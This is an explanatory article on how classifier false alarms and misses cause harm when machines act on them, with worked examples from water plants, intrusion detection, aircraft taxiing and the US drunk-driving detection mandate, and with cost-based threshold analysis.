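# False Positives and False Negatives in Machine Learning Systems That Control Machines and Infrastructure

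## What a classifier's mistake does when a machine acts on it

In machine learning, a classifier is a program that learns from examples to sort cases into categories, as a spam filter does. Engineers also connect classifiers to physical equipment, so that a car brakes when its software detects a pedestrian, a network device drops a command that resembles an attack, or a plant shuts down when its sensor readings look like a fault. Much of this equipment belongs to operational technology, the computers and networks that run machinery such as pumps, valves and generators.

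Classifiers make two kinds of mistake. A false positive, or false alarm, is a report of an attack, fault or obstacle that is not there. A false negative, or miss, is a failure to report one that is. In a spam filter, either mistake does little harm. When software acts on the output by operating brakes or circuit breakers, the same mistakes can cut off a town's water, wreck a generator, expose private data or kill someone. The frequency of mistakes depends on the classifier and its settings, but the harm depends mostly on what the machine does next, which is a separate design decision, often made by other people.

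### Scores, thresholds and counts

Most classifiers produce a score, often between 0 and 1, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which the system treats a case as positive. Google's teaching page *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* uses the example of two emails that a model scores at 0.99 and 0.51. A threshold of 0.5 sends both to the spam folder, while a threshold of 0.95 sends only the first. Raising the threshold generally means fewer false alarms and more misses, and lowering it means the opposite. A better classifier makes this tradeoff less severe but rarely eliminates it. Google warns against using 0.5 as a default when one kind of mistake does more harm than the other or when one kind of case is rare, and classifiers that guard infrastructure nearly always meet both conditions.

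Suppose a pump controller at a water plant receives 10,000 commands in a year. Attackers forged 20 of them and the plant's operators sent the rest. A classifier checks every command, with these (invented) results:

| | Forged command | Genuine command |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags it | 16 (true positives) | 50 (false positives) |
| Classifier passes it | 4 (false negatives) | 9,930 (true negatives) |

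Engineers call this table a confusion matrix, and most of the vocabulary of the field consists of ratios between its cells.

- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the classifier flags: 50 out of 9,980, or 0.5 percent.
- The miss rate is the share of real cases that it fails to flag: 4 out of 20, or 20 percent. (Papers often print the complement, recall, which here is 80 percent.)
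- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real: 16 out of 66, or 24 percent.
- The base rate is how often the event occurs among all the cases: 20 out of 10,000, or 0.2 percent.

Precision is this low, despite the low false-positive rate, because genuine commands far outnumber forged ones. Accuracy, which Google defines as the proportion of all classifications that were correct, is 99.5 percent, but this doesn't show that the classifier is useful, because a program that passed every command would reach 99.8 percent.

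Authors do not use these names consistently. *AquaFusionNet* (2025), which describes a system that monitors drinking water for contamination, reports a "false positive rate" of 2.3 percent, but this figure is the share of high-risk alerts that laboratory tests did not confirm, which is one minus precision. At the invented plant, one minus precision is 76 percent and the ordinary false-positive rate is 0.5 percent, so a reader who mistook one for the other would be off by a factor of about 150.

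### Attacks and accidents

The classifier at the water plant is a security classifier, which detects attacks such as hostile traffic, a stolen login or a forged command. A safety classifier detects an obstacle, a fault or an impaired driver. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight other agencies, makes the same distinction. It uses "safety" to mean physical safety, in systems that can harm people or property, and "security" to mean the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information.

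Pedestrians do not try to evade a detector, so the miss rate engineers measured on last year's pedestrians is a fair guide to next year's if the streets and weather stay similar. A miss rate measured on last year's attacks is a much weaker guide, because an attacker can look for an input that scores below the threshold.

*SRLR* (2025) presents an attack detector for programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run pumps and valves. The detector learns rules that connect sensor readings to the state of the equipment, and it flags violations. Its false-positive rate is 0.0068. In one false alarm, the valve had closed but the water in the tank took time to return to its normal level, so the detector kept flagging a period labeled normal in the test data. In another, the detector flagged a pump as soon as it started, before the pipe burst, and the early warning counted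 as an error. An operator might well have wanted that alarm. Whether it was false depends on when the person who labeled the data thought the trouble began.

### From score to loss

A false positive or false negative does no harm by itself. In the sequence that leads to a loss, a sensor delivers data, the classifier turns the data into a score, the threshold turns the score into a yes or a no, the system responds or fails to respond, something physical changes, and someone bears the consequences.

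Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works through most of this chain for an aircraft system that warns pilots when they taxi toward a No Entry sign. A neural network marks each image from a forward-facing camera as containing a sign or not. Other software checks the results in groups of 12 and confirms a sign only if enough of them are positive. A controller can then send a warning to the cockpit or a signal to the brakes. At the maximum taxiing speed of 30 knots, with a sign 85 meters ahead, the aircraft travels about 46 meters during the pilot's three-second reaction and another 20 while braking, which leaves a little over one second to collect the 12 images.

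Pai's analysis treats the loss of the cockpit warning as a minor failure, permitted once per thousand flight hours, because pilots look for the signs themselves and the warning is only a backup for a distracted crew. This reasoning does not apply to the brakes, which Pai leaves out of the analysis. If the network controlled the brakes directly, a falsely detected sign could cause a sudden stop without a pilot checking it first, even though the network and its error rates would be the same.

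Many classifier mistakes never affect what the machine does. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) considers a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The car's tracking software remembers objects from image to image, so it loses the vehicle only after nine consecutive misses, and by the paper's calculation five more lead to a crash. A miss rate averaged over all images is therefore a poor predictor of collisions, because it does not show whether the misses are consecutive. Pai points out that a network that has stopped learning always gives the same wrong answer to the same input, and successive images of one stopped car are nearly identical, so there is reason to expect consecutive misses.

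The danger of a perception error also depends on distance. *The missing link* (2021), a proposal for arguing that a car's perception software is safe enough, separates hazardous errors from benign ones. Missing a nearby vehicle may be dangerous, while the same error far down the road may not matter, so engineers can count only the misses within, for example, 20 meters. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2021) combines a confusion matrix with a model of the car's controller to calculate the probability that the car meets a formal safety requirement. In a simple case with a pedestrian on the sidewalk, that probability varies with precision and recall, but also with the parameters of the vehicle.

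Engineers have more freedom to choose the response than any other link between a classifier's mistake and its consequences. In network security, intrusion detection raises an alert about suspicious traffic, while intrusion prevention also blocks it. Other machines brake, trip (disconnect equipment) or shut down, on the assumption that a stopped or disconnected machine is safe. However, *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), the US government's main handbook on the subject, notes that shutdowns or disconnections used to contain an incident may themselves affect operations. The response also affects where the threshold should be. Many sites are remote and have no permanent staff, so a temperature alarm may have to go off earlier to leave time for someone to get there.

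### What people lose

The losses come in four kinds: denied service, money, privacy and bodily harm. Either mistake can lead to any of them.

Denied service is the obvious price of a false alarm that triggers a shutdown, and CISA lists unnecessary downtime among the effects of erroneous AI alarms. Misses deny service more indirectly, by leaving an intruder free to do it. In the summer of 2026 hackers broke into controllers at US water utilities, changed passwords to lock out the operators and disconnected equipment. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), this led to boil-water notices and long stretches of manual operation. (No classifier figures in those accounts, and the scale is open to dispute: SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* gives the agency's view that none of the attacks had yet caused significant disruption.)

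CISA illustrates the financial cost of these mistakes with a fictional but realistic classifier that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. After a false alarm, the owner replaces a healthy part. If the classifier misses a failure, the generator breaks down without warning, and the owner pays for the repair and the downtime.

A classifier's mistake can expose private information even if nothing physical moves. A smart speaker that mistakes ordinary talk for its wake word starts recording, which is a false positive. A detector that misses an intruder lets that person copy data. Even routine measurements from a plant are sensitive, and CISA notes that voltages, pressures and flow rates can give outsiders insight into an organization's activities.

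People usually associate misses with bodily harm. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, cite a fatal crash in which a car in autopilot mode failed to brake for a tall white truck under a bright sky. False alarms also injure people, for example when a car brakes hard for nothing and the driver behind hits it. Varshney and Alemzadeh use the word "harm" only for outcomes above some threshold of severity, and they observe that society sets that threshold differently for different machines, tolerating far more deaths on the roads than in commercial aviation.

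### One water plant, three responses

The hypothetical water plant shows how much the response to an alarm matters. In one of its 50 false alarms, the level in the town's storage tank is dropping late at night, and an operator sends a legitimate command to speed up a pump. The classifier scores the command above the threshold because the hour is unusual.

If the detector only alerts an analyst, the command goes through and the pump speeds up. The analyst spends perhaps fifteen minutes finding out that nothing was wrong. Fifty such alerts a year take about twelve hours. On this basis, *Hybrid CNN-LSTM Framework for Intelligent Cyber Attack Detection and Prevention* (2026) makes the common argument that an undetected intrusion has succeeded, whereas a false alert "has merely created noise."

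Too many false positives can lead people to introduce false negatives. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites a security operations center, where analysts watch for attacks, that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01 percent corresponded to true attacks. Analysts cannot keep up with that many alerts for long, so they narrow the rules by adding exclusions for harmless activity. In the collection of rules that the paper examines, an attacker could satisfy 64.1 percent of the exclusions based on file paths just by choosing a file name, and so avoid triggering those rules.

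If the detector blocks the command, the pump stays slow and the tank keeps dropping. The operator sends the command again, which may fail for the same reason, and then phones someone who can drive to the pump. Depending on how full the tank was, the result is an annoyance or a loss of pressure across town. This is why MITRE's *Network Intrusion Prevention* (2019), an entry in a widely used catalog of attack techniques and defenses, tells plants to configure blocking so that it does not disrupt real-time traffic for control or safety. The problem is sharper in electrical substations, where protective devices open circuit breakers based on a constant stream of measurements. *Cyber Attacks Detection, Prevention, and Source Localization in Digital Substation Communication* (2025) explains that software which discards too many genuine measurements as forgeries prevents the protection from working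 properly and in time. In its tests, the false positives were mainly genuine messages that had arrived more than three milliseconds late.

If the detector is set to stop the pumps, the same false alarm leaves the whole town with only the water in the tank. If that runs out before the pumps restart, pressure falls, contaminated groundwater can seep into the pipes, and the utility has to tell people to boil their water. Fifty false alarms a year would stop the pumps nearly every week. No utility would put up with that, so someone would switch the detector off, which would raise its miss rate to 100 percent.

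The score, the threshold and the false-positive rate were identical in all three cases.

When a detector misses a forged command, it does nothing, whatever response the engineers have connected to it. If one of the four forged commands that got through triples the dose of a treatment chemical, the overdosed water flows to customers under all three designs until another safeguard intervenes, such as a hard limit in the dosing pump, a laboratory sample, or an operator who notices the odd reading. But the stronger the response, the worse a miss is compared with a detection. If the detector only sends alerts and the analyst reads them the next morning, the water has already reached people's kitchens, and catching the command would have helped the town little. If the detector blocks commands, catching it would have prevented the overdose.

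Strong responses can also make a miss more harmful by encouraging people to drop other safeguards. CISA warns that operators who rely too much on AI may overlook critical safety information when the AI misses it, and may lose the skills to run the equipment by hand. The attacks on water utilities, during which the displays looked normal, give some idea of how a miss looks from the control room. The Philadelphia Inquirer quotes a July 2026 advisory on hackers who had altered the logic of controllers so that systems could enter unsafe conditions "without notifying operators of the anomalies."

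CISA advises limiting AI's active control of plant equipment unless a human is in the loop, which in effect means choosing the response whose false alarms do the least harm. This is often feasible for a suspicious valve command, since a person can take a minute to check it. Varshney and Alemzadeh note that such manual review suits only applications with long enough time scales. When a system must act within milliseconds, as a circuit breaker does, the only option left is a mechanism that stops operations in a reasonable manner, and every false alarm triggers it.

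## Why rare events produce mostly false alarms

At the hypothetical water plant, the classifier flagged only 0.5 percent of genuine commands, yet three out of four flags were wrong. The same thing happens wherever a classifier looks for something rare, and a line of algebra shows why.

Let b be the base rate, m the miss rate and f the false-positive rate. Among all the cases, a share b(1 − m) are real and flagged, and a share (1 − b)f are harmless and flagged. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

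precision = b(1 − m) / [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f]

This is a form of Bayes' rule. It converts m and f, which engineers can measure in testing, into the chance that an alarm is real, which is what an operator wants to know. At the water plant, b is 0.002, m is 0.2 and f is 0.005, which gives the same 24 percent as the count did.

When events are rare, 1 − b is close to 1, so precision depends mainly on how the false-positive rate f compares with b(1 − m), the fraction of cases that are real events the system detects. If the two are equal, about half the alarms are false. If an event occurs once in 10,000 cases and the false-positive rate is one in 1,000, there are about ten false alarms for every real one, even if the detector never misses.

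*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applied this reasoning to computer security. The base-rate fallacy is people's habit of ignoring the base rate when they judge such probabilities. Axelsson argued, against the usual view at the time, that false alarms are the limiting factor for an intrusion detector. The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, gives the example of a small computer network that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. One record in 50,000 is therefore part of an intrusion. With a false-positive rate of one in 100,000, about two thirds of the alarms are correct if the detector catches every intrusion, and 58 percent are correct if it catches only 70 percent of them. With a false-positive rate of one in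 1,000, only about 2 percent of the alarms are correct, even if the detector catches every intrusion.

In this example, however, the detector is nearly always right when it raises no alarm, whatever its miss rate, because intrusions are so rare. A lack of alarms is therefore no evidence that the detector works.

A detector that makes one decision a second makes 86,400 a day, so even a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent means about 86 false alarms a day. The table assumes that the detector catches 90 percent of real events and that each event lasts one second.

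| False-positive rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real, at one event a day | Share that are real, at one event a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 86 a day | 1% | 0.03% |
| 0.01% | 9 a day | 9% | 0.3% |
| 0.001% | 6 a week | 51% | 3% |
| 0.0001% | 1 every 12 days | 91% | 26% |

Catching every event instead of 90 percent of them would raise the figure in the first row from 1.0 to 1.1 percent. A plant that goes years between attacks would have worse results than those in the last column.

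### Cars that refuse to run for drunk drivers

In 2021 the US Congress ordered regulators to require technology in new passenger cars that detects an impaired driver and prevents or limits driving. Under the law, known as the HALT Drunk Driving Act, the technology can monitor how the person drives, measure whether their blood alcohol has reached the legal limit (0.08 grams per deciliter in every state but one), or do both. It must work passively, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the agency that has to write the rule, takes to mean without any action by the people in the car.

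NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a report to Congress from February, supplies the numbers for a calculation. Americans make an estimated 227 billion driving trips a year, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020. On those figures about one trip in 1,800 has an impaired driver. NHTSA has not decided how accurate the technology must be, but it uses 99.9 percent as an illustration. Suppose that every car screened every trip and made mistakes on 0.1 percent of impaired trips and 0.1 percent of sober ones, where "sober" means under the legal limit. In a year:

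| | Impaired driver | Sober driver |
|---|---|---|
| Car refuses | 126.9 million | 226.9 million |
| Car runs | 127,000 | 226.6 billion |

Sober drivers would receive about 64 percent of all refusals, more than 600,000 a day. The detector would still stop nearly all drunk driving, so it is hard to call it bad. As at the water plant, accuracy is a poor measure, because a car with no detector, which lets everyone drive, would be 99.94 percent accurate.

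NHTSA's own figure is much lower. It told Congress that 99.9 percent accuracy could result in "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year, counting wrongful refusals and missed drunk drivers together. It showed no calculation. An error rate of 0.1 percent over 227 billion trips would produce 227 million errors, so the agency either rounded very loosely or assumed fewer trips.

The agency may have been considering the early years, since a standard would apply only to new cars. If a tenth of all trips took place in cars with the detector, there would be about 23 million errors, and if one trip in a hundred did, there would be about 2 million. These figures happen to match the two ends of the agency's range.

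NHTSA may instead have meant accuracy among people who have been drinking, since it complains specifically about error rates "around the legal limit". There is a good physical reason to expect more errors there. In Allen, Campbell and colleagues' *Driver Alcohol Detection System for Safety (DADSS)*, the engineers developing a breath sensor with NHTSA's support model each reading as the true alcohol level plus random noise. For a driver at 0.07, just under the limit, the noise pushes the reading over 0.08 one time in ten. This happens one time in 10,000 at 0.05, and less than one time in 10 million for a driver with no alcohol.

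In about 2 percent of drives in the data, the driver has some alcohol in the blood. If the 0.1 percent error rate applied only to those drives, there would be around 5 million errors a year.

The example sensor does not meet that standard. Allen and colleagues put its overall specificity (the share of drivers under the limit whom it lets drive) at 99.97 percent. At their count of 600 million drives a day, that would mean roughly 68 million wrongful refusals a year. Nearly all of these would involve drivers with blood alcohol levels between 0.05 and 0.08, and only about 21,000 would involve people who had drunk nothing.

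The 68 million figure is probably too high because the model applies the one-in-ten error rate to everyone in that band. The 21,000 figure is probably too low because the model leaves out broken sensors and substances that interfere with the reading, such as mouthwash, which would cause errors for people who had not been drinking.

It therefore matters a great deal which technology the cars use, because a breath sensor mostly inconveniences people who have had several drinks but are still under the legal limit, while a system that monitors driving can wrongly flag any driver. Representative Thomas Massie, who led an effort to defund the law, gives the example of a mother who swerves in a snowstorm to avoid a neighbor's pet and whose car then deactivates itself (Carrier Management, 2026). An older NHTSA simulator study distinguished drivers above the limit from those below it with 73 to 86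 percent accuracy, using about eight minutes of driving.

The 64 percent figure is also uncertain, because nobody knows the base rate well. Allen and colleagues estimate from roadside and travel surveys that 0.55 percent of drives have a driver over the limit, about ten times the rate that NHTSA's figures imply. In comments to the regulator, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that car insurers fund, cites surveys that found 1.5 percent of drivers over the limit on weekend nights and 0.4 percent in Virginia Beach (IIHS 2024). With a base rate of 0.55 percent and the same 0.1 percent error rates, only about 15 percent of refusals would hit sober drivers, but cars would still refuse sober drivers about 226 million times a year, nearly as often as before. The base rate therefore matters much more to an argument about whether refusals are usually correct than to one about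 how many sober people are stranded.

### The replies, and the missing rule

Automakers made a similar argument before NHTSA did. Their trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, wrote in 2024 that a false positive on one trip in 10,000 could stop "thousands" of unimpaired drivers each day. The number would be about 62,000, based on NHTSA's trip count.

Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD), which campaigned for the law, mostly answers the objection that the technology does not exist yet. MADD's June 2026 fact sheet, *HALT Drunk Driving Law*, says the technology "already exists today" and lists suppliers who plan to sell it. It does not discuss false positives or the 99.9 percent figure. When NHTSA reported to Congress in December 2024, MADD objected mainly that the agency had given no timeline.

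The replies that deal with false alarms are older than the 99.9 percent figure. IIHS told NHTSA not to wait for ideal technology, and it accepted the idea of starting with a limit of 0.15 and lowering it to 0.08 as the sensors improve. With the noise in Allen and colleagues' example, a driver at 0.08 would be eight or nine standard deviations below the 0.15 cutoff, so random error would almost never stop anyone who was legal to drive. But IIHS estimates that preventing all trips by drivers at 0.15 or above would save 7,020 lives a year, compared with 10,158 for drivers at 0.08 or above.

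Consumer Reports (2024), the product-testing organization, opposed the higher starting limit for that reason and preferred to combine an alcohol sensor with a camera. If the car blocks the driver only when both sensors indicate impairment, someone who has just used mouthwash can still drive if the camera detects nothing wrong. This works to the extent that the two sensors make unrelated mistakes. It would help less with a driver whose blood alcohol level is 0.07, who may well look a little drunk too.

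The law required a final rule by November 15, 2024, but allowed a three-year extension. By July 2026 NHTSA had issued neither a standard nor a final rule, according to Consumer Reports' *No, Your Car Isn’t Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027* (2026), and 2027 models will not have to carry the technology. *Kill-Switch Update* (Fix, 2026), an opinion column hostile to the mandate, described the same lack of progress in late October. NHTSA's February report gives no date for a proposal. The House voted 268 to 164 in January 2026 against removing the law's funding, and in April MADD (2026) was opposing another amendment to repeal it.

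### When the detector keeps checking

The calculation for the cars assumed one decision per trip, which is roughly what a breath sensor makes when it tests the driver before the car moves. A system that monitors the driving has to make decisions throughout the trip, just as an intrusion detector does while the plant is running. Engineers usually divide the incoming data into short time windows and have the classifier score each one.

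If the windows are independent of one another, the chance of at least one false alarm in n windows is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

because (1 − f)ⁿ is the chance that every window passes quietly. With f at 0.1 percent, the chance is about 10 percent after 100 windows and 50 percent after 693. After an hour of one-second windows it is 97 percent. To keep it under 1 percent for that hour, the false-positive rate per window would have to be below about three in a million.

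The chance of missing an attack, by contrast, falls as the attack spans more windows. If a detector misses each attack window with probability m and one alarm is enough, it misses an attack lasting k windows with probability m to the power k. A detector that misses 20 percent of attack windows would miss a five-window attack only 0.03 percent of the time. Designers can give up some of this sensitivity to reduce false alarms by requiring several positive windows before the machine responds.

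Both formulas require windows to be independent, which real windows rarely are. Suppose each window covers the last 60 seconds and the classifier scores a new one every second. Neighboring windows then share 59 of their 60 seconds, so a single odd reading appears in 60 consecutive windows and may set off dozens in a row or none. The average number of falsely flagged windows per hour is still 3.6, because averages add up whether or not the windows are independent. But if false flags come in runs of 30, there is about one run every eight hours, and the chance of a false alarm in a given hour is about 11 percent instead of 97.

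If each of n windows has a false alarm probability of f, but how the errors cluster is unknown, the chance of at least one false alarm can only be placed between f and n times f, capped at 100 percent. For an hour of one-second windows at 0.1 percent, that range is 0.1 to 100 percent. The practical remedy is to run the detector on many hours of normal operation and count separate alarms. Misses can similarly be counted by whole event, as some tests of protective relays in power grids do with faults.

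The same problem affects retests, which IIHS suggests offering to drivers who are refused. In Allen and colleagues' model, a driver at 0.07 fails one test in ten. If the sensor's errors were independent from one test to the next, only one in 100 such drivers would fail twice. A retest would also raise the chance that a driver at 0.095 gets through from 5 percent to nearly 10. But mouthwash can leave enough alcohol in the breath to exceed the legal limit for up to 15 minutes, so a retest after one minute is likely to repeat the mistake. IIHS wants the waiting time set with this in mind. A badly calibrated sensor would keep making the same error however long the driver waited.

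### What people do when most alarms are false

If each false alarm takes fifteen minutes to check, the 86 a day from the one-decision-a-second detector would take an analyst more than 21 hours. Staff therefore start to check only some of the alarms, and more attacks go unhandled than the detector's miss rate in testing would suggest. If the detector misses a share m of attacks and staff check a share r of the alarms in time to act, the share of attacks that go unhandled is 1 − (1 − m)r. For example, if a detector misses 10 percent of attacks and staff check half its alarms in time, 55 percent of attacks go unhandled.

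Axelsson suspected that operators would give up well before the workload became impossible. In the imagined network, they get 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, and "no one will care less when the alarm goes off." No experiments had tested this in intrusion detection when the paper appeared in 2000, so Axelsson drew on research about operators in power stations, paper mills, steel mills and large ships. Axelsson concluded that most operators would have lost faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false, but one researcher's reading of work from other settings doesn't establish 50 percent as a tipping point. Axelsson also cites security lore from 1948 that an intruder should try to get around an alarm during working hours, when the staff are used to false ones.

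Aircraft maintenance companies report the same strain and are adapting their strategies to balance accuracy and risk, according to Aviation Week's *False Alerts Test Trust In Predictive Maintenance Systems*. The security analysts do something similar when they add exclusions to individual detection rules.

A driver can't ignore a car's refusal to start, so people who are fed up with a lockout have to defeat the device or get rid of it. American drivers have gotten rid of one before. In the 1970s the government required interlocks that kept a car from starting until the driver had buckled up. Allen and colleagues describe the public outcry and note that Congress eliminated the requirement, after which manufacturers removed the interlocks. Drivers rejected these interlocks even though they could clear them in seconds. Wrongful refusals by an alcohol sensor could do far more harm, such as stranding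 someone overnight in bad weather. The public accepts airbags, which sometimes inflate when they shouldn't and sometimes fail to inflate, but a driver doesn't have to get past an airbag to start every trip.

Drivers who want to defeat an alcohol detector could cover the camera or have a sober passenger breathe toward the sensor. IIHS proposes that the car should not move, or should run only at reduced speed, whenever a sensor is blocked, damaged or disconnected. That would make tampering pointless, but a sensor that breaks on its own would also lock out a sober driver, adding a source of false positives unrelated to alcohol.

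## Choosing the threshold by the cost of each error

Stranding a sober driver and letting a drunk one onto the road are both errors, but error rates alone don't show how many of one are worth accepting to avoid one of the other. Decision theory handles this by attaching a cost to each mistake. With C_FP for the cost of a false alarm, C_FN for the cost of a miss, and b, m and f for the base rate, miss rate and false-positive rate as before, the expected cost per decision is

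b × m × C_FN + (1 − b) × f × C_FP

Suppose the hypothetical water plant loses $10,000 whenever a forged command gets through and pays $20 in an analyst's time for each false alarm. The errors then cost about $4.10 per command, including $4.00 from misses, or $41,000 over the year's 10,000 commands. The plant would save more by catching one more forged command than by eliminating all 50 false alarms.

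The same costs determine the threshold. Let p be the probability that a particular command is forged, given everything the detector can observe. Flagging it is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of flagging is (1 − p) × C_FP. The expected cost of passing it is p × C_FN. Flagging is cheaper when p × C_FN is larger than (1 − p) × C_FP, which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

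Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives this rule and points out that only the ratio of the costs affects the decision, so doubling both changes nothing. The rule can also favor acting on an event that probably isn't real. Elkan's example is a bank that refuses a large credit card payment even though it is most likely legitimate.

### A $20 review and a $1 million shutdown

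If a review costs $20 and a missed attack costs $10,000, the threshold is 20/10,020, or about 0.2 percent, so an analyst should look at a command even if the odds are hundreds to one that it is harmless. Howe, Morin and colleagues (2024) use these two costs in *A cost-sensitive approach for managing intrusion alerts in OT environments* to point out that an organization that reviews 200 false alarms to find one such attack spends $4,000 and is still $6,000 ahead.

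If the same detector is connected to the pumps, so that every alarm causes a shutdown costing $1 million, the threshold becomes 1,000,000/1,010,000, or about 99 percent. Nearly every command that was worth reviewing would then fail to justify a shutdown.

The formula behind the 99 percent threshold counts only the cost of mistakes and treats correct decisions as free. But a shutdown costs $1 million even when the attack is real, and no sensible owner would pay that to prevent $10,000 of damage, however certain the attack. The 99 percent threshold is right only if the attack would itself have stopped the plant for just as long and done $10,000 of damage on top, so that catching it saves the $10,000. Elkan recommends measuring the costs of all four outcomes (both mistakes and both correct decisions) from one baseline. If a response costs the same whether or not the event is real, and fully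 prevents the loss, the threshold is the cost of the response divided by the loss it prevents. That is still 0.2 percent for the review, and it is 1 percent for a $1 million shutdown that prevents a $100 million disaster.

Published cost tables can assign different costs to the same outcome. Elkan found this error in a well-known set of German loan records, whose table assigns a cost of zero to refusing a bad customer and one to refusing a good customer. The bank's cash flow is the same in both cases because it makes no loan.

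### From scores to probabilities

The rule compares the threshold with a probability, but a classifier's score often isn't one. Many training sets contain a far higher proportion of attacks than a real plant would see. If half the training commands were forged, a score of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9 to 1 that a command is forged. If only 0.2 percent of the plant's commands are forged, the correct odds are 9 to 499, a probability of about 1.8 percent. That is high enough for a review but far too low for a shutdown. Elkan proves a general version of this correction, which assumes that forged and genuine commands each look the same at the plant as they did in training, an assumption that an attacker can break.

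Even without this distortion, some methods produce scores that are too extreme. They may still rank cases in the right order, and then engineers can choose the threshold by trial on labeled data, using the ROC curve. This curve plots the share of real events caught, 1 − m, against the false-positive rate f as the threshold moves. Lowering the threshold a little adds false alarms, at a price of (1 − b) × C_FP for each unit of f, and catches more events, which saves b × C_FN for each unit of detection. It is worth continuing until the two balance, which happens where the slope of the curve equals

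(1 − b) × C_FP / (b × C_FN)

For the plant where a review costs $20, the slope is about 1, so lowering the threshold saves money as long as each percentage point added to the false positive rate adds more than one point to the detection rate. If 400 more reviews a year would catch two more forged commands, the plant would spend $8,000 to save $20,000. When a false positive causes a $1 million shutdown, the slope is about 50,000, and the best threshold is at the far left of the curve, where the detector almost never raises an alarm.

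Teams that never choose a threshold usually get the 0.5 that Google warns against. It is the default in the popular programming library scikit-learn, as described in the library's *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*. Under the formula, 0.5 is right only when a miss and a false alarm have equal costs. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) show in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that ranking detectors by accuracy also relies on the assumption of equal costs.

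### A trial on industrial networks

Howe and colleagues tested how much money an intrusion detection system might save by accounting for the cost of errors. They used recorded traffic from two small networks, a 3D-printing testbed and a simulated electrical utility, with labeled attacks such as network scans and forged commands. Their system gives more weight to expensive mistakes during training, then sets a separate threshold for each type of attack to minimize expected cost.

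They priced a false alarm at $10 of analyst time. For the printing network, they estimated that a successful attack would cost $20,000 in lost material, assumed that 1 percent of misses lead to such a loss, and divided the resulting $200 among three attack types, or $67 each. For the utility, they started from a $1 million outage and arrived at $2,500 for each attack type. These costs made up the baseline scenario. In the other three scenarios, they respectively raised the cost of attacks, weighted the cost of each attack type by how often it occurred, and combined those weighted costs with a $50 false alarm. They ran all four scenarios on both networks, for a total of eight tests.

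Compared with a system trained to treat all mistakes equally, the full system cut costs by 59 percent on average, with savings ranging from 5 to 85 percent, and lost 1.25 percent of accuracy. Accuracy understates the loss in performance because 98 percent of the utility's traffic was normal. F1, a score that combines precision and recall, fell by about 8 percent on average and by 28 percent in the utility's high-damage scenario.

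The dollar savings are hypothetical and depend heavily on the assumed costs. Howe and colleagues trained and evaluated the system with the same costs, so it was bound to have an advantage over a rival trained without them. They did not test what happens when those costs are wrong. The costs could easily be off by a factor of ten, since the 1 percent chance that a miss causes a loss is an assumption. For the high-damage scenario, the paper's text describes a tenfold increase in the cost of attacks, but its cost table shows a hundredfold increase.

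Some of the assigned costs are also hard to defend. Having three attack types in the data doesn't cut the cost of a missed attack to a third. The total also includes a cost for every missed packet (a single network message). The printing network's data has 21,303 scan packets, but an analyst who sees alerts for most of a scan has already found it. In the frequency-weighted scenarios, a missed packet from an attacker secretly intercepting traffic costs $4, because such packets are rare, while one from a mere scan costs $196. With a false alarm at $10, the formula puts the threshold for interception at 71 percent, and the system accordingly neglected some of the rarer attacks. The total already reflects frequency through the number of packets, so these scenarios count it twice.

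The thresholds alone, applied to an ordinarily trained model, lowered costs in five tests and raised them in three, in one case to about thirteen times the original. Howe and colleagues attribute this to the printing data, where attacks were not rare. Whatever the cause, the result of adding a cost formula to a classifier needs checking. The savings also don't carry over to a detector that acts automatically. Every alert in this study went to an analyst, and a $10 false alarm is very different from one that blocks a command or stops a generator.

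### The break-even price of a wrongful lockout

The same reasoning gives a break-even cost for an alcohol detector's wrongful refusals of sober drivers. NHTSA puts the yearly cost of deaths from alcohol-impaired driving at about $165 billion. It multiplies the 12,429 deaths in 2023 by the 94 percent of such crashes in which alcohol was a cause, and by $14.1 million per death. At the agency's illustrative 99.9 percent accuracy, there would be about 227 million wrongful refusals a year, so the break-even cost is about $730 per refusal. If the average cost is lower than that, counting taxis, missed shifts, fear and the occasional disaster, the detector does more good than harm.

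The $730, which NHTSA does not calculate itself, assumes that every car has the detector, that refusals prevent essentially every death alcohol causes, that the devices are free, and that only deaths count. Other sources give alternative figures for some of the inputs. EconoTimes' *Trump Links Impaired-Driving Enforcement to Laken Riley Act* (2026) gives NHTSA's 2024 count of 11,904 deaths, and AAA's *June 2026 Impaired Driving Campaign Methodology* (2026) gives the Department of Transportation's value per death for that year, $13.7 million. IIHS's estimate of 10,158 lives saved a year is somewhat lower than the death toll NHTSA used. MADD's *HALT Fact Sheet* (2025) cites an older NHTSA estimate of $296 billion for the whole cost to society, including injuries.

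| Assumption changed | Break-even cost of a wrongful refusal |
|---|---|
| None | $730 |
| 2024 deaths and value per death | $680 |
| 10,158 lives saved | $630 |
| $296 billion total cost | $1,300 |
| Half the deaths prevented | $360 |
| Wrongful refusals on 0.01% of sober trips | $7,300 |
| Wrongful refusals on 1% of sober trips | $73 |

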